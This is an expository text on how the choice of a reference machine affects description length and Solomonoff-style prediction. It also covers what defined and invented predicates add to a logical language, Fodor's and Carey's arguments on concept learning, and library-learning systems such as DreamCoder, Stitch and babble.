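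A more practical case is a language in which every program is certain to finish. This suits a system that tests thousands of candidate concepts, since none can hang. But such a language can't contain its own interpreter. Suppose it could, and number its functions f₁, f₂ and so on. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be in the language, say as number k, so g(k) would equal both f_k(k) and f_k(k) + 1, which is impossible. A designer who wants every test to finish therefore keeps the theorem's guarantee in only one direction. The shortest program in a universal language is never longer than the shortest in the restricted one by more than a constant, but there is no such limit in the other direction.

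### When data makes up for a bad machine

The choice of machine also affects a learner's predictions. Solomonoff turned description length into a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. Each program of length l has weight 2^(−l), and the probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict the next symbol, the learner compares the weights of the possible continuations.

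With this prior, a hypothesis that takes 40 extra bits starts with odds a trillion times worse. Suppose it is correct and predicts every observation with certainty, while its rival treats each one as a coin toss. Each observation then doubles the odds in its favour, so 40 observations make up for the 40 extra bits. Making up for 10,000 extra bits would take 10,000 such observations, which is still modest for a system that learns from a large dataset. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the general form of this result. On a sequence generated by a program, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so switching machines changes this limit only by a constant.

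When data is scarce, the prior determines which of the hypotheses that fit the data a learner prefers. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0. However, the formula x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with remainders taken after division by 19, fits the same three points and sends 0 to 9. It looks contrived because it is longer than x in ordinary notation. In a language that had the cubic as a primitive, it could be the shorter of the two. One more well-chosen observation would show which formula is wrong, but a learner that has to act after three must choose between them by their length in its own language.

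More data can't always make up for a poor choice of primitives, for two reasons. First, Solomonoff's ideal learner weighs all programs at once, which no real computer can do. If a system has to search for its hypotheses, 40 observations may be enough to confirm the right program, but they don't help the system find it among 10¹⁸ others. Second, the guarantee covers only data with a computable source. Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

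A poor choice of primitives does much more harm when the learner chooses its own data. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an ideal agent that puts a universal prior on all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They pick an arbitrary rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and construct a prior that favours an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once it deviates. If the prior favours this environment by a thousand to one, deviating appears to be worth less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The agent therefore follows the rule whenever it expects more than that from doing so. As long as it does, its observations are the same as they would be in the normal environment, so it never learns that deviating would not end its rewards.

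In a task that rewards correct predictions, such a prior can keep AIXI following a rule that predicts one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing. This result is awkward for the invariance theorem because the constant is so small. When the odds are a thousand to one, the bad machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the good one. In the other direction, the interpreter has to specify the rule, which is short for "do nothing". So two machines can be close by the theorem's measure and still lead to completely different behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can ease the problem, for instance if the agent picks a hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploration is also risky, because an agent that tests every threat will sometimes test a real one.

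### The search for a natural machine

Most of these difficulties would go away if one reference machine were clearly the right one. Müller looked for it using the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The machine with the million-bit primitive can imitate the sensible one with a single bit, while the sensible one needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller therefore considered a random walk among the universal machines, where each step goes to a machine that the current one imitates after reading one more random bit. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, they would give every machine a probability that didn't depend on where the walk began.

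Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle into stable frequencies. There is an endless sequence of universal machines, each of which almost always leads to a slightly modified copy of itself, and a walk that enters at the start has at least a 28 per cent chance of never leaving. Some smaller families of machines do have stable frequencies, but so does any family made by systematically renaming their outputs, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one set of names. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. The renaming argument is persuasive against a unique answer, but weaker against the more modest hope that all the machines people would actually consider lie close together.

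Kolmogorov held that hope, and many researchers are content with it. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the field usually treats the choice of machine as largely insignificant because its theorems hold for every universal machine. That may reassure a mathematician, but it doesn't help someone with limited computing resources. One could also require that any acceptable machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other using short interpreters. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the question to the choice of the standard machine. Their ten-bit example also suggests that the limit on interpreter length would have to be very tight.

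Researchers have recently tended to accept the dependence on the choice of machine and look for ways to find a good one. Young assigns starting weights to all universal machines, then uses a dataset to shift weight towards those that predict it well. As the dataset grows, the average excess error goes to zero. But Young also proves that this method yields exactly the same set of predictors as Solomonoff's, so the problem of choosing a machine remains as the problem of choosing the starting weights.

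Ebtekar and colleagues measure description length relative to everything the learner already has, instead of seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. For a reader who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" completely describe the play, while another reader would need the full text. They prove that another predictor can outperform theirs only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This agrees with Silva's result for search, in that a good set of primitives contains knowledge about future problems. Bauwens and colleagues suggest, half seriously, that a large language model could serve as the reference machine, since it assigns probabilities to strings and has learned from much of what people have written. They add that everyone would first have to agree on which model and training data to use.

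How much the constant matters depends on how much data the system has or how many attempts it can make. A gap of 10,000 bits is negligible for a system that predicts a billion symbols, but a gap of 40 bits can put a concept out of reach of a system that searches by trial and error. The search is shorter if the system can find the missing pieces separately. Silva analyses a family of problems with hidden yes-or-no choices. When 40 choices must all be right before the score improves, even the best search by score needs about 550 billion attempts on average, compared with about 2,000 when the score improves with each correct block of ten.

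## What a new definition adds to a language

A system that has built something useful can name it and use it to build more, as AM did when it used divisors to find primes. An explicit definition of this kind never lets a language state anything new, but it can make some statements far shorter. Other ways of introducing a term do let the language state new things. The difference matters for Jerry Fodor's argument that learning can't add expressive power.

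### Two conditions on a definition

Suppose we add a defined term to a language L and call the result L⁺. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the two conditions that logicians traditionally place on such a definition.

- Eliminability: every formula of L⁺ is provably equivalent, in L⁺, to some formula of L.
- Conservativeness: every formula of L that is provable in L⁺ is already provable in L.

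The definition of "prime" in the language of multiplication and equality meets both conditions, but a careless definition may not. Suppose we define root(n) as the number that gives n when multiplied by itself. Then every whole number has a whole root, so 2 would have to be a square. That claim is false, and it uses only the old vocabulary, so the definition isn't conservative. To avoid this, mathematicians prove that a function has exactly one value for each input before they name it.

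A definition that meets both conditions doesn't change what the language can express, but it can change what a program does. For instance, each of AM's tasks concerned one named concept, so a formula without a name could never be the subject of a task.

### How much shorter a statement can get

Take any function f₀ and define a series of functions, each of which applies the previous one twice:

```
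f₁(x)  = f₀(f₀(x))
f₂(x)  = f₁(f₁(x))
...
f₃₀(x) = f₂₉(f₂₉(x))
```

The function f₁ applies f₀ twice, f₂ applies it four times, and f₃₀ applies it 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 times. Leaving out brackets, the 30 definitions take 180 symbols. In a language that can only apply functions, the same expression without names has more than a billion. (The definitions save writing but not computing. A machine that follows them literally still applies f₀ a billion times.)

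The saving is much smaller in first-order logic, which adds connectives, and quantifiers that range over individual objects. Let Pₙ(x, y) mean that 2ⁿ applications of f₀ lead from x to y. The obvious definition of the next relation goes through a halfway point z:

Pₙ₊₁(x, y): ∃z (Pₙ(x, z) ∧ Pₙ(z, y))

This mentions Pₙ twice, so the formula roughly doubles in length each time we replace a name by its definition. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, describes a way to rewrite such definitions so that the earlier relation occurs only once. Here it gives

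Pₙ₊₁(x, y): ∃z ∀u ∀v (((u = x ∧ v = z) ∨ (u = z ∧ v = y)) → Pₙ(u, v))

Each level now adds only 22 symbols, again without brackets, so 30 levels take about 660 symbols without any names. Avigad (2003), in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, proves more generally that in any classical first-order theory that proves there are at least two objects, definitions can be removed from a proof in polynomial time, so the proof can grow only polynomially. The number of symbols a name saves therefore depends on what the base language can already do.

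### Lemmas and sets

Removing lemmas from a proof can lengthen it far more than removing definitions. A lemma is an intermediate result that later steps can use. First-order logic can prove the same theorems without lemmas, but Pudlak shows that the increase in proof length can exceed any fixed number of repeated exponentials.

Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, replies to the logician Harvey Friedman, who gives an example. Suppose that a property P holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for a number, it holds for the next. Then P holds for a tower of eight 2s, meaning 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. The direct proof goes up one number at a time. A lemma can speed this up by using another property:

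Q(x): for every z, if P(z) then P(z + 2ˣ)

Q holds for 0, because adding 2⁰ = 1 is a single step. If Q holds for x, it also holds for x + 1, because adding 2ˣ twice adds 2ˣ⁺¹. If Q holds for k, then P holds for 2ᵏ, because we can start from P(0) and add 2ᵏ. Like P, Q holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next, so we can build a third property from Q in the same way. Each round adds one level to the tower, so seven rounds starting from 2 give a tower of eight 2s. Friedman estimates that the full proof takes about ten pages, and that without lemmas it would not fit in the solar system.

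George Boolos found an even more extreme example in 1987, in a paper called *A Curious Inference*. It has five premises, where s(x) is the number after x:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, s(x)) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
- D holds for 1
- if D holds for x, it holds for s(x)

The conclusion is that D holds for f(5, 5). Here f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, so f(3, 4) is already 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger. According to Ketland, a first-order proof needs at least f(4, 4) symbols. Standard first-order systems allow lemmas, but adding one level per lemma no longer helps much, because the number of levels is itself too large to write down.

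With second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets, the proof takes a page or two. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and also contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. The main step shows that if x and y are in N, so is f(x, y). Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5). The set of things for which D holds is inductive, so D holds for everything in N, including f(5, 5).

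The proof is short because the language can express statements about all inductive sets. The name N isn't necessary, since we could replace it with its definition, but it did help a machine find the proof. Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, divided the argument into fourteen lemmas to check it on a computer. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, needed to supply only one or two definitions before automated theorem provers could find a proof. These definitions didn't add to what the language can express.

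### Terms that extend a language

A new term can be conservative without being eliminable. The standard example is a truth predicate for arithmetic. Logicians give every sentence of arithmetic a code number, add a predicate True, and for each sentence add an axiom that True holds for its code number exactly when the sentence holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these axioms prove nothing new about numbers in the old vocabulary. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can replace the new predicate.

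Such terms can replace an infinite list of axioms with a finite one. Suppose a language has only equality and the usual logical symbols, and we want to state that there are infinitely many objects. We can state that there are at least two, at least three, at least four and so on, but no finite set of axioms in this vocabulary will do. If we add a relation "<", three axioms are enough:

- nothing is less than itself
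- if x < y and y < z, then x < z
- for every x there is some y with x < y

Every object then has a greater one, which has a greater one still, and the chain never returns to an earlier object. The axioms add no facts about equality beyond those in the infinite list. But we can't eliminate "<", because the old vocabulary doesn't let us distinguish objects well enough to order them.

Stephen Kleene proved in 1952 that extra predicates can do this for a very wide range of theories. If a computer program can list all the theorems of a first-order theory, some finite set of axioms with additional predicates gives exactly the same theorems in the old vocabulary. If the logic includes equality, the theory must also have no finite models, meaning that no finite collection of objects satisfies it. Zach explains that the new predicates describe a small amount of arithmetic, in which numbers serve as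 codes for sentences. One predicate picks out the codes of the theory's axioms, and another is a truth predicate for its language. The infinite list can then be replaced by a single statement that all the axioms are true. William Craig and Robert Vaught strengthened the theorem in 1958.

### Recursion and invented predicates

A recursive definition uses the term it defines. Whether it extends a language depends on what the language already has. In Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of addition and multiplication, we can define powers by m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m. The second equation uses powers to define powers, but the two equations are provably equivalent in the theory to an explicit definition, so recursion adds only convenience there.

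In a language for family trees whose only relation is "parent", recursion adds a great deal. We can define grandparent with two parent links and great-grandparent with three. But an ancestor may be any number of generations back, and no first-order formula built from "parent" and equality covers every case in every family tree. Two recursive rules do:

- x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of y
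- x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of some z and z is an ancestor of y

Inductive logic programming, the field that learns logical rules from examples, relies on recursion in the same way. Its learners sometimes add relations that nobody supplied, which is called predicate invention. Stahl's *Predicate Invention in ILP* connects this with Kleene's theorem. A learner can memorise a finite list of examples, but to cover an infinite set with finitely many rules, it needs a finite axiomatization. Kleene's theorem shows that the right new predicates will make one possible.

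Multiplication is an example from Stahl, in *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming*. The learner sees facts such as multiply(2, 3, 6), meaning that 2 · 3 = 6, and can use only "multiply", 0 and s in its rules. No finite set of such rules is correct. With a new predicate, which people would call "add", four rules are enough:

```
multiply(0, y, 0)
multiply(s(x), y, z)   if  multiply(x, y, w) and add(w, y, z)
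add(0, y, y)
add(s(x), y, s(z))     if  add(x, y, z)
```

To work out 2 · 3, the program first finds that 1 · 3 is 3 and then adds another 3. To add 3 and 3, it reduces the problem to 2 + 3, then 1 + 3, then 0 + 3, and counts back up to 6. If we try to remove "add" by replacing it with its own rules, another "add" appears in the result, however often we repeat this. (The number language with successor could define addition explicitly, but it started with multiplication, which this learner has to construct.)

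Stahl concludes that in such a language any new predicate that is strictly necessary must be recursive, because the learner could replace a non-recursive one with its definition. Many invented predicates are merely convenient, such as "parent" for a learner that already has "mother" and "father". Several systems could find it with an operation that compares two rules for "grandmother" (a mother's mother and a father's mother), keeps what they share and moves the difference into a new predicate:

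```
grandmother(x, y)  if  mother(x, z) and new(z, y)
new(z, y)          if  mother(z, y)
new(z, y)          if  father(z, y)
```

*Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) describes CIGOL, a system that uses a restricted form of this operation when doing so shortens the stored rules. Later library-learning systems developed this criterion much further. CIGOL then prompts its human teacher to name the new concept, just as AM's user named concepts. Another system, MENDEL, accepts a new predicate only if further generalisation produces a rule in which the predicate calls itself.

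No algorithm can decide in general whether a learner needs a new predicate. Muggleton and De Raedt conclude that the learner has to rely on heuristics to decide unless the designer restricts the language. For instance, if only finitely many rule sets are possible, the learner can try them all and invent a predicate when none works.

Adding predicates to a language doesn't always help. Stahl considers a language in which everyone mentioned in a rule's conditions must also appear in its conclusion. Such a language can't define "grandparent" from "parent", because the rule has to mention the person in between. Inventing predicates doesn't get around this, since their rules have the same restriction. Stahl also proves that in a language without functions such as s, where the rules concern a fixed, finite set of objects, new predicates never let a learner succeed where it had failed.

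### Fodor's argument

Fodor's argument, which he set out in *The Language of Thought* in 1975, applies something like eliminability to the mind.

1. To learn a concept C, a learner forms hypotheses about which things are C and tests them against experience.
2. The successful hypothesis has the form "x is C if and only if x is F".
3. To test this hypothesis, the learner must already be able to represent F.
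4. If the hypothesis is correct, F applies to exactly the same things as C.
5. So the learner could already express whatever C adds, and learning has not increased its expressive power.

Fodor then argued that most everyday concepts have no definition in simpler terms. He concluded that they must be innate because, in his view, they can't be built from other concepts or learned as primitives.

Steps 2 to 5 are correct for explicit definitions. In predicate invention, no expression in the learner's old vocabulary can replace "add", which makes it an apparent counterexample. But the designers had already allowed rules with new predicate symbols and recursion, and the four rules for multiplication were available in that larger language from the start. A defender of Fodor can always answer an apparent gain by counting the means of extending the language as part of it.

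The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first step. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that a learner can acquire symbols before being able to represent what they mean, and uses counting as her main example. Young children can recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what the words mean. They first learn to give one object when asked, then months later two, and then three. They can already keep track of a few objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but according to Carey neither ability lets them represent a number like seven exactly. Then they notice that moving to the next word corresponds to adding one object. Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The recited words serve as placeholders, which means the child knows how they relate to each other before knowing what they mean.

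Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006) that the child's evidence covers only a short stretch of the list and doesn't show how the list continues. After the last familiar word, the numbers might start again at one, like the hours on a clock. Noticing that the next word means one more object can't rule this out unless the child already knows that numbers don't loop. In that case, the bootstrapping account assumes part of the concept it was supposed to explain.

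Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman answered with a working model in *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought*, published in 2012. Their learner starts with operations on sets, tests for sets of one, two and three objects, the order of the number words, and recursion. It searches for a program that gives the right word for a set, and balances how well each program fits the data against how complex it is. Early on, it prefers programs that handle only sets of one, then of one or two, then of up to three. As examples of larger sets accumulate, a recursive program becomes worth its extra cost:

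```
how-many(S):
   if S has one item:  "one"
   otherwise:          the word after how-many(S with one item removed)
```

For a set of three, this gives the word after the word after "one", which is "three". The program suddenly works for every set the list of words can cover, much as children suddenly grasp how counting works. The model can also represent number systems that loop, but these need extra conditions that make them more complex, and ordinary counting data doesn't support them. So the learner doesn't need to know in advance that numbers don't loop.

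This answers part of the objection of 2006, but it means granting the first step of Fodor's argument. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield replied in 2013 that the model learns by combining its fifteen primitives and testing the results statistically, just as Fodor described. They also pointed out that what it learns about "one" to "ten" is compatible with numbers that stop at ten or loop back to one. The program doesn't settle this, because it only moves to the next word in the child's list. If that list looped, the same program would produce numbers that loop.

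A learner that searches a fixed space of hypotheses ends up with one of them, so the claim about theoretical expressive power still holds. But Fodor's conclusion about innate concepts does not follow, because being able to express a concept is different from having it. The space can be enormous even when its primitives are few and simple. A child who can combine sets, words and recursion still has to find the combination that gives seven, and the names they acquire along the way can determine whether they find it.

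The first step is also doubtful as a description of all learning. Neural networks, for example, learn by gradually changing their weights rather than by testing stated hypotheses, although Fodor's point about a fixed range of possibilities still applies to them. People can also learn a word when someone points at what it refers to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone looks at a branch and names the insect on it "Charlie". The description "the insect on that branch" may fit many insects, most of them too small to see, but the speaker's experience picks out one. The old language may have had no way to refer to that insect, so the name may be impossible to eliminate. Fodor could reply that the speaker must already have been able to see the insect and single it out. That is true, but this ability and the insect's presence made the new word possible, and neither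 was an expression in the speaker's language.

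## Library learning in DreamCoder and its successors

A system that writes its own definitions has to choose which expressions to name. AM used worth ratings computed by Lenat's hand-written formulas, while CIGOL kept a new predicate if it shortened the stored rules. Library learning applies CIGOL's criterion to programs. The system solves a set of tasks, looks for code fragments that recur in its solutions, and turns those that save the most space into new functions in its language. DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, combines this with a neural network that learns to guide the search for programs.

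### The cycle

DreamCoder starts with a library of primitives and a collection of tasks, typically 100 to 200. A task might consist of several lists of numbers, each paired with its sorted version. DreamCoder then repeats three phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for a program that solves each task. A neural network takes the task's examples as input and estimates which functions the solution is likely to use. DreamCoder then generates programs in order of estimated probability, runs them on the examples, and keeps up to five that work.

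In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that its solutions share. The shared part is often hidden. Suppose one solution doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number:

```
double(xs):     if xs is empty: the empty list
                otherwise: (first + first), followed by double(rest)

decrement(xs):  if xs is empty: the empty list
                otherwise: (first − 1), followed by decrement(rest)
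```

We can replace "first + first" with g(first), where g(z) = z + z, and "first − 1" with g(first), where g(z) = z − 1. The two programs now differ only in g. The rest is a function called map, which applies a given function to every item of a list. DreamCoder finds map by rewriting its solutions in many equivalent ways, considering only rewritings within a few steps of the original. According to *DreamCoder*, there are still about 10¹⁴ of these in this example. The program stores their common parts once, in a structure of about a million nodes that takes minutes to compute. It then adds to its library the function that improves its overall score the most, and repeats this until no addition helps.

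In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the network. Half of the training examples are replays of tasks it has solved. For the other half, it assembles random programs from its library and runs them on inputs from real tasks to create new tasks. It then searches for the simplest solution to each new task and trains the network to predict that solution. DreamCoder needs these invented tasks because a couple of hundred real ones are too few to train a network. They also become more useful as the library grows. In a drawing domain, early programs produced mostly single line segments, and later ones produced elaborate patterns.

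Write x for a task, ρ for a program, L for the library and Q for the network's estimate. The three phases are then:

```
wake:         choose ρ to maximise   P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L),  for each task x
abstraction:  choose L to maximise   P(L) · ∏ₓ max P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L)
dreaming:     train Q so that        Q(ρ | x) ≈ P(ρ | x, L)
```

For tasks with fixed inputs and outputs, P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program gives the right outputs and 0 if it doesn't. P(ρ | L) is the product of the probabilities of all the functions in the program, so longer programs tend to be less probable. The maximum in the second line is over the rewritings of each task's solutions. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, give the remaining term, P(L), as proportional to exp(−λ · size), where size is the total length of the library's functions and λ sets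 how heavily length counts. If we take negative logarithms, the abstraction phase becomes a search for the library that minimises

bits to write L + the sum over all tasks of the bits to write the shortest solution in L

### When a name pays for itself

Suppose a language has eight symbols that take 3 bits each, and a fragment of 10 symbols occurs 12 times in the solved programs. Together, the occurrences take 10 × 3 × 12 = 360 bits. If we name the fragment, we can write it out once, in 30 bits, and then write the name 12 times. The language now has nine symbols, so each takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and the 12 names take about 38 bits. The total is about 68 bits, a saving of 292.

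However, every other symbol in the programs now takes 0.17 more bits to encode. If there are 1,000 of them, this adds 170 bits and reduces the net saving to 122 bits. If there are 2,000, it adds 340 bits, and naming the fragment makes the total 48 bits longer.

The loss arises because every symbol has the same code length. DreamCoder instead gives each function its own probability, so a rare name can have a long code and barely lengthen the others. If code lengths match how often each symbol occurs, the 12 uses of the name take about 77 bits among 1,000 other symbols, each of which needs only 0.017 more bits. The net saving is then about 236 bits, or about 224 with 2,000 other symbols.

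Adding a named fragment to the library shortens the programs that contain it, which makes them easier to find. Programs that don't contain it become harder to find because there are more strings to search. If the vocabulary grows from eight symbols to nine, the number of possible 15-symbol strings rises from about 35 trillion to 206 trillion. Wong and colleagues warn that poor abstractions can do harm for this reason. DreamCoder's network reduces the problem by giving a low probability to functions that look irrelevant to the task, which leaves fewer options to consider at each step.

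### Sorting, drawing and physics

DreamCoder was tested in eight domains: list processing, text editing, drawing, building towers of blocks, recognising text patterns such as phone numbers, fitting curves, physics, and basic recursive programming. The list domain had 218 problems, half of them held back for testing. Starting from general list operations, DreamCoder built about 20 new functions. It learned to filter a list, used this to find the largest item, used that to find the nth largest, and then sorted lists by taking the largest item, the second largest and so on. Its sorting program makes five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. Written in the original primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and by the paper's estimate a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

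In text editing, DreamCoder trained on 128 automatically generated tasks and then tried 108 problems from a 2017 competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7 per cent before training and 79.6 per cent afterwards. With the competition's more generous computing limits, it solved 84.3 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for the best entrant. The competition supplied a hand-made set of primitives for each problem, but DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

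The DreamCoder paper compared the full system with versions that lacked either the network or library learning, and with one that saved whole solutions as new functions without looking for shared parts. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain tested. The difference was largest in drawing and tower building, where it solved nearly all of them and no alternative passed 60 per cent. Runs whose libraries had more layers of functions built on other functions also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.79). This correlation alone doesn't show that depth helps, since an easier domain might produce both deeper libraries and higher scores. The network improved results among libraries of the same depth, and runs with the network also ended with deeper libraries.

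In the physics experiment, DreamCoder had to find 60 laws and identities, taken from exam revision sheets, from numerical data. The starting library had arithmetic and a few list operations, including map, but no vector operations. DreamCoder first used the list operations to build vector addition, vector length and the inner product (multiplying matching components and adding the results). It then built a general template for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. After eight cycles, it had learned 93 per cent of the laws. However, people had prepared the data by writing vectors as lists of numbers and giving each task measurements that obeyed a single law, whereas a physicist has to find out which quantities belong together.

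### Starting from early LISP

In another experiment, the designers took away map and the other ready-made list functions. They gave DreamCoder a small set of primitives from the LISP of 1959, such as taking the first item of a list, taking the rest, and adding an item to the front. It had 20 tasks of the kind found in introductory programming courses. After about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of total processor time, it had solved all 20. It had also rebuilt much of the standard vocabulary of list programming, starting with a function called fold:

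```
fold(f, start, xs):
   if xs is empty: start
   otherwise:      f(first, fold(f, start, rest))
```

Fold works through a list and combines its items into one result. If the combining function is addition and the starting value is 0, fold adds up the list. If the combining function applies another function to each item and puts the answer at the front of the list built so far, fold becomes map. DreamCoder next found unfold, which does the opposite and builds a list from a starting value. It defined the other functions, including map, filter and the length of a list, in terms of fold and unfold.

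DreamCoder's initial primitives included the Y combinator, so it did not have to invent recursion. This operator takes a description of one step of a calculation, with a gap where the function should call itself, and returns the recursive function. Without it or a ready-made function like fold, a program in this typed language could examine only a fixed number of a list's items, however long the list was. The Y combinator therefore expanded the range of functions the language could express, which nothing DreamCoder learned afterwards did. Even fold is an explicit definition in this language, because the Y combinator supplies its recursion.

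Every function in these libraries is built from the original primitives, so library learning helps a system find more programs in practice but doesn't change which programs it can express. DreamCoder found a sorting program within ten minutes using its learned library, while a search using only the original primitives would effectively never have finished.

The tasks also determine what goes into a library. Map was a good function to add because many of the supplied tasks did something to every item of a list. DreamCoder works on problems that people have judged worth solving, whereas AM chose its own topics and wasted much of its time on poor ones. DreamCoder's designers list the ability to generate problems as an important next step. They also doubt that starting with so little built in is the best route to AI, because it takes so much computing time, and recommend building in rich general-purpose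 tools.

### Changing the base language

If library learning can't extend the span, the choice of starting primitives should limit what a system can solve, and experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) show that it does. ARC is a set of puzzles from 2019 in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Newer AI systems have far surpassed the scores below, but the older scores make it possible to separate the effects of the language and the search.

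*Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (Ouellette, 2024) presents GridCoder, which uses a neural network to guide its search but doesn't learn a library. Its first language had 74 primitives, each of which turned one or two whole grids into another grid. Only 29 of the 400 puzzles in ARC's evaluation set had a solution in this language. GridCoder solved 23 of them, so a perfect search would have solved only six more.

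Ouellette then added primitives by hand. With 15 more, mainly for finding and changing separate objects in a grid, GridCoder solved 31 puzzles. Another nine, for selecting objects by features such as size and symmetry, brought the total to 33. GridCoder still solved the same share of the original 29, so the larger language hadn't made the search noticeably worse. But Ouellette retrained the network on new kinds of puzzles each time, which may account for some of the gain.

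GridCoder's network also gave almost no probability to program structures that were missing from its training data, such as a row of five copies of a grid when the training puzzles had at most four. GridCoder solved one of ten puzzles with unfamiliar structures. When Ouellette let it start a new search from the grid that a partial program had produced, it solved eight.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, adapted DreamCoder to ARC. An earlier version by Alford and colleagues had five primitives and solved 23 of the 400 easier puzzles. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee wrote a language of 77 primitives and solved 70. Icecuber, a conventional search program with 142 hand-written functions, solved 209. The programs with more primitives solved more puzzles, but they also differed in other ways. The version with five primitives had no neural network to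 guide it, and Icecuber's author had solved 100 of the harder puzzles by hand before choosing its functions.

The functions that DreamCoder learned on ARC helped it solve only a few more puzzles, while the network almost doubled the number it solved. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest that their primitives were already so powerful that few useful combinations were left to turn into new functions. In some cases the learned functions made the results worse. DreamCoder favored them because they were common in earlier solutions, so it used them where a simpler primitive would have worked, and more of its programs fitted the examples but failed on the new grid.

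### Finding abstractions faster

DreamCoder's method of rewriting programs becomes impractical as they get longer. Stitch, which Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced, builds the new function directly instead. Suppose the solved programs contain these three expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) · 2
- 3 + 4 · (3 + x)
- 2 · (3 + x · (2 + 1))

Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills it in step by step. The partial pattern "3 + something" matches four places, including the "3 + x" inside the second expression. The more detailed pattern 3 + a · b matches three of those places. If we call this pattern f(a, b), the expressions become f(2 + 4, 2), f(4, 3 + x) and 2 · f(x, 2 + 1).

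Adding detail to a pattern can only remove matches, and a match cannot save more than the size of the code it covers. Stitch can therefore bound the savings from any completion of a partial pattern. If it has already found a function that saves 20 symbols, it can discard a partial pattern whose matches cover only 15, along with all its completions.

On DreamCoder's own programs, Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used about a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries usually compressed the programs as well or better. The exceptions were in list processing, because Stitch can't discover functions like map that take another function as input. Map's pattern appears only after "first + first" is rewritten as g(first), where g doubles its input. Bowers and colleagues showed that a small amount of rewriting before the search recovers many of these functions in less than 2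 per cent of DreamCoder's computing time. They also ran both systems on collections of 250 drawing and building programs, with average program lengths between 76 and 189 symbols per collection. Stitch finished in seconds or minutes, but DreamCoder found no abstractions after hours of running.

Stitch compares how programs are written, so it can miss a similarity between 2 + 1 and 1 + 3. Babble (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) also takes a list of equations as input, such as x + y = y + x. It uses a data structure called an e-graph to store all the forms of a program that the equations allow, then looks for the most specific pattern that two pieces of code share. For 2 + 1 and 1 + 3, that pattern is x + 1.

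An example from the babble paper shows how much a trivial difference in notation can matter. Three programs that draw polygons have a total size of 208 units, and learning a function for scaled polygons reduces this to 72, including the function itself. Some of the programs contain an instruction to scale a shape by 1, which has no effect. Deleting these instructions shrinks the programs to 196 units, but a method that compares just the text then gets them down to only 81, because the scaled and unscaled polygons no longer look alike. Given the equation "a shape equals itself scaled by 1", babble still reaches 72. It also compressed DreamCoder's programs better than DreamCoder did, in far less time. However, people have to supply the equations, so part of the improvement comes from human knowledge of the domain. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) also uses rewriting,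 to find new functions for mathematical software.

### Descriptions and names

Compressing old solutions doesn't always produce the function that will be most useful later. Wong and colleagues give the example of a program that draws a hexagon with sides of length 3. If most solved drawings have sides of this length, the best compression may come from a function that draws only polygons with such sides, whereas a programmer would probably let the length vary. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) examines how people form abstractions when the kinds of tasks they face change. It also notes that DreamCoder-style learning only partly explains how people reuse abstractions, and that models needed other preferences, such as one for efficient movements.

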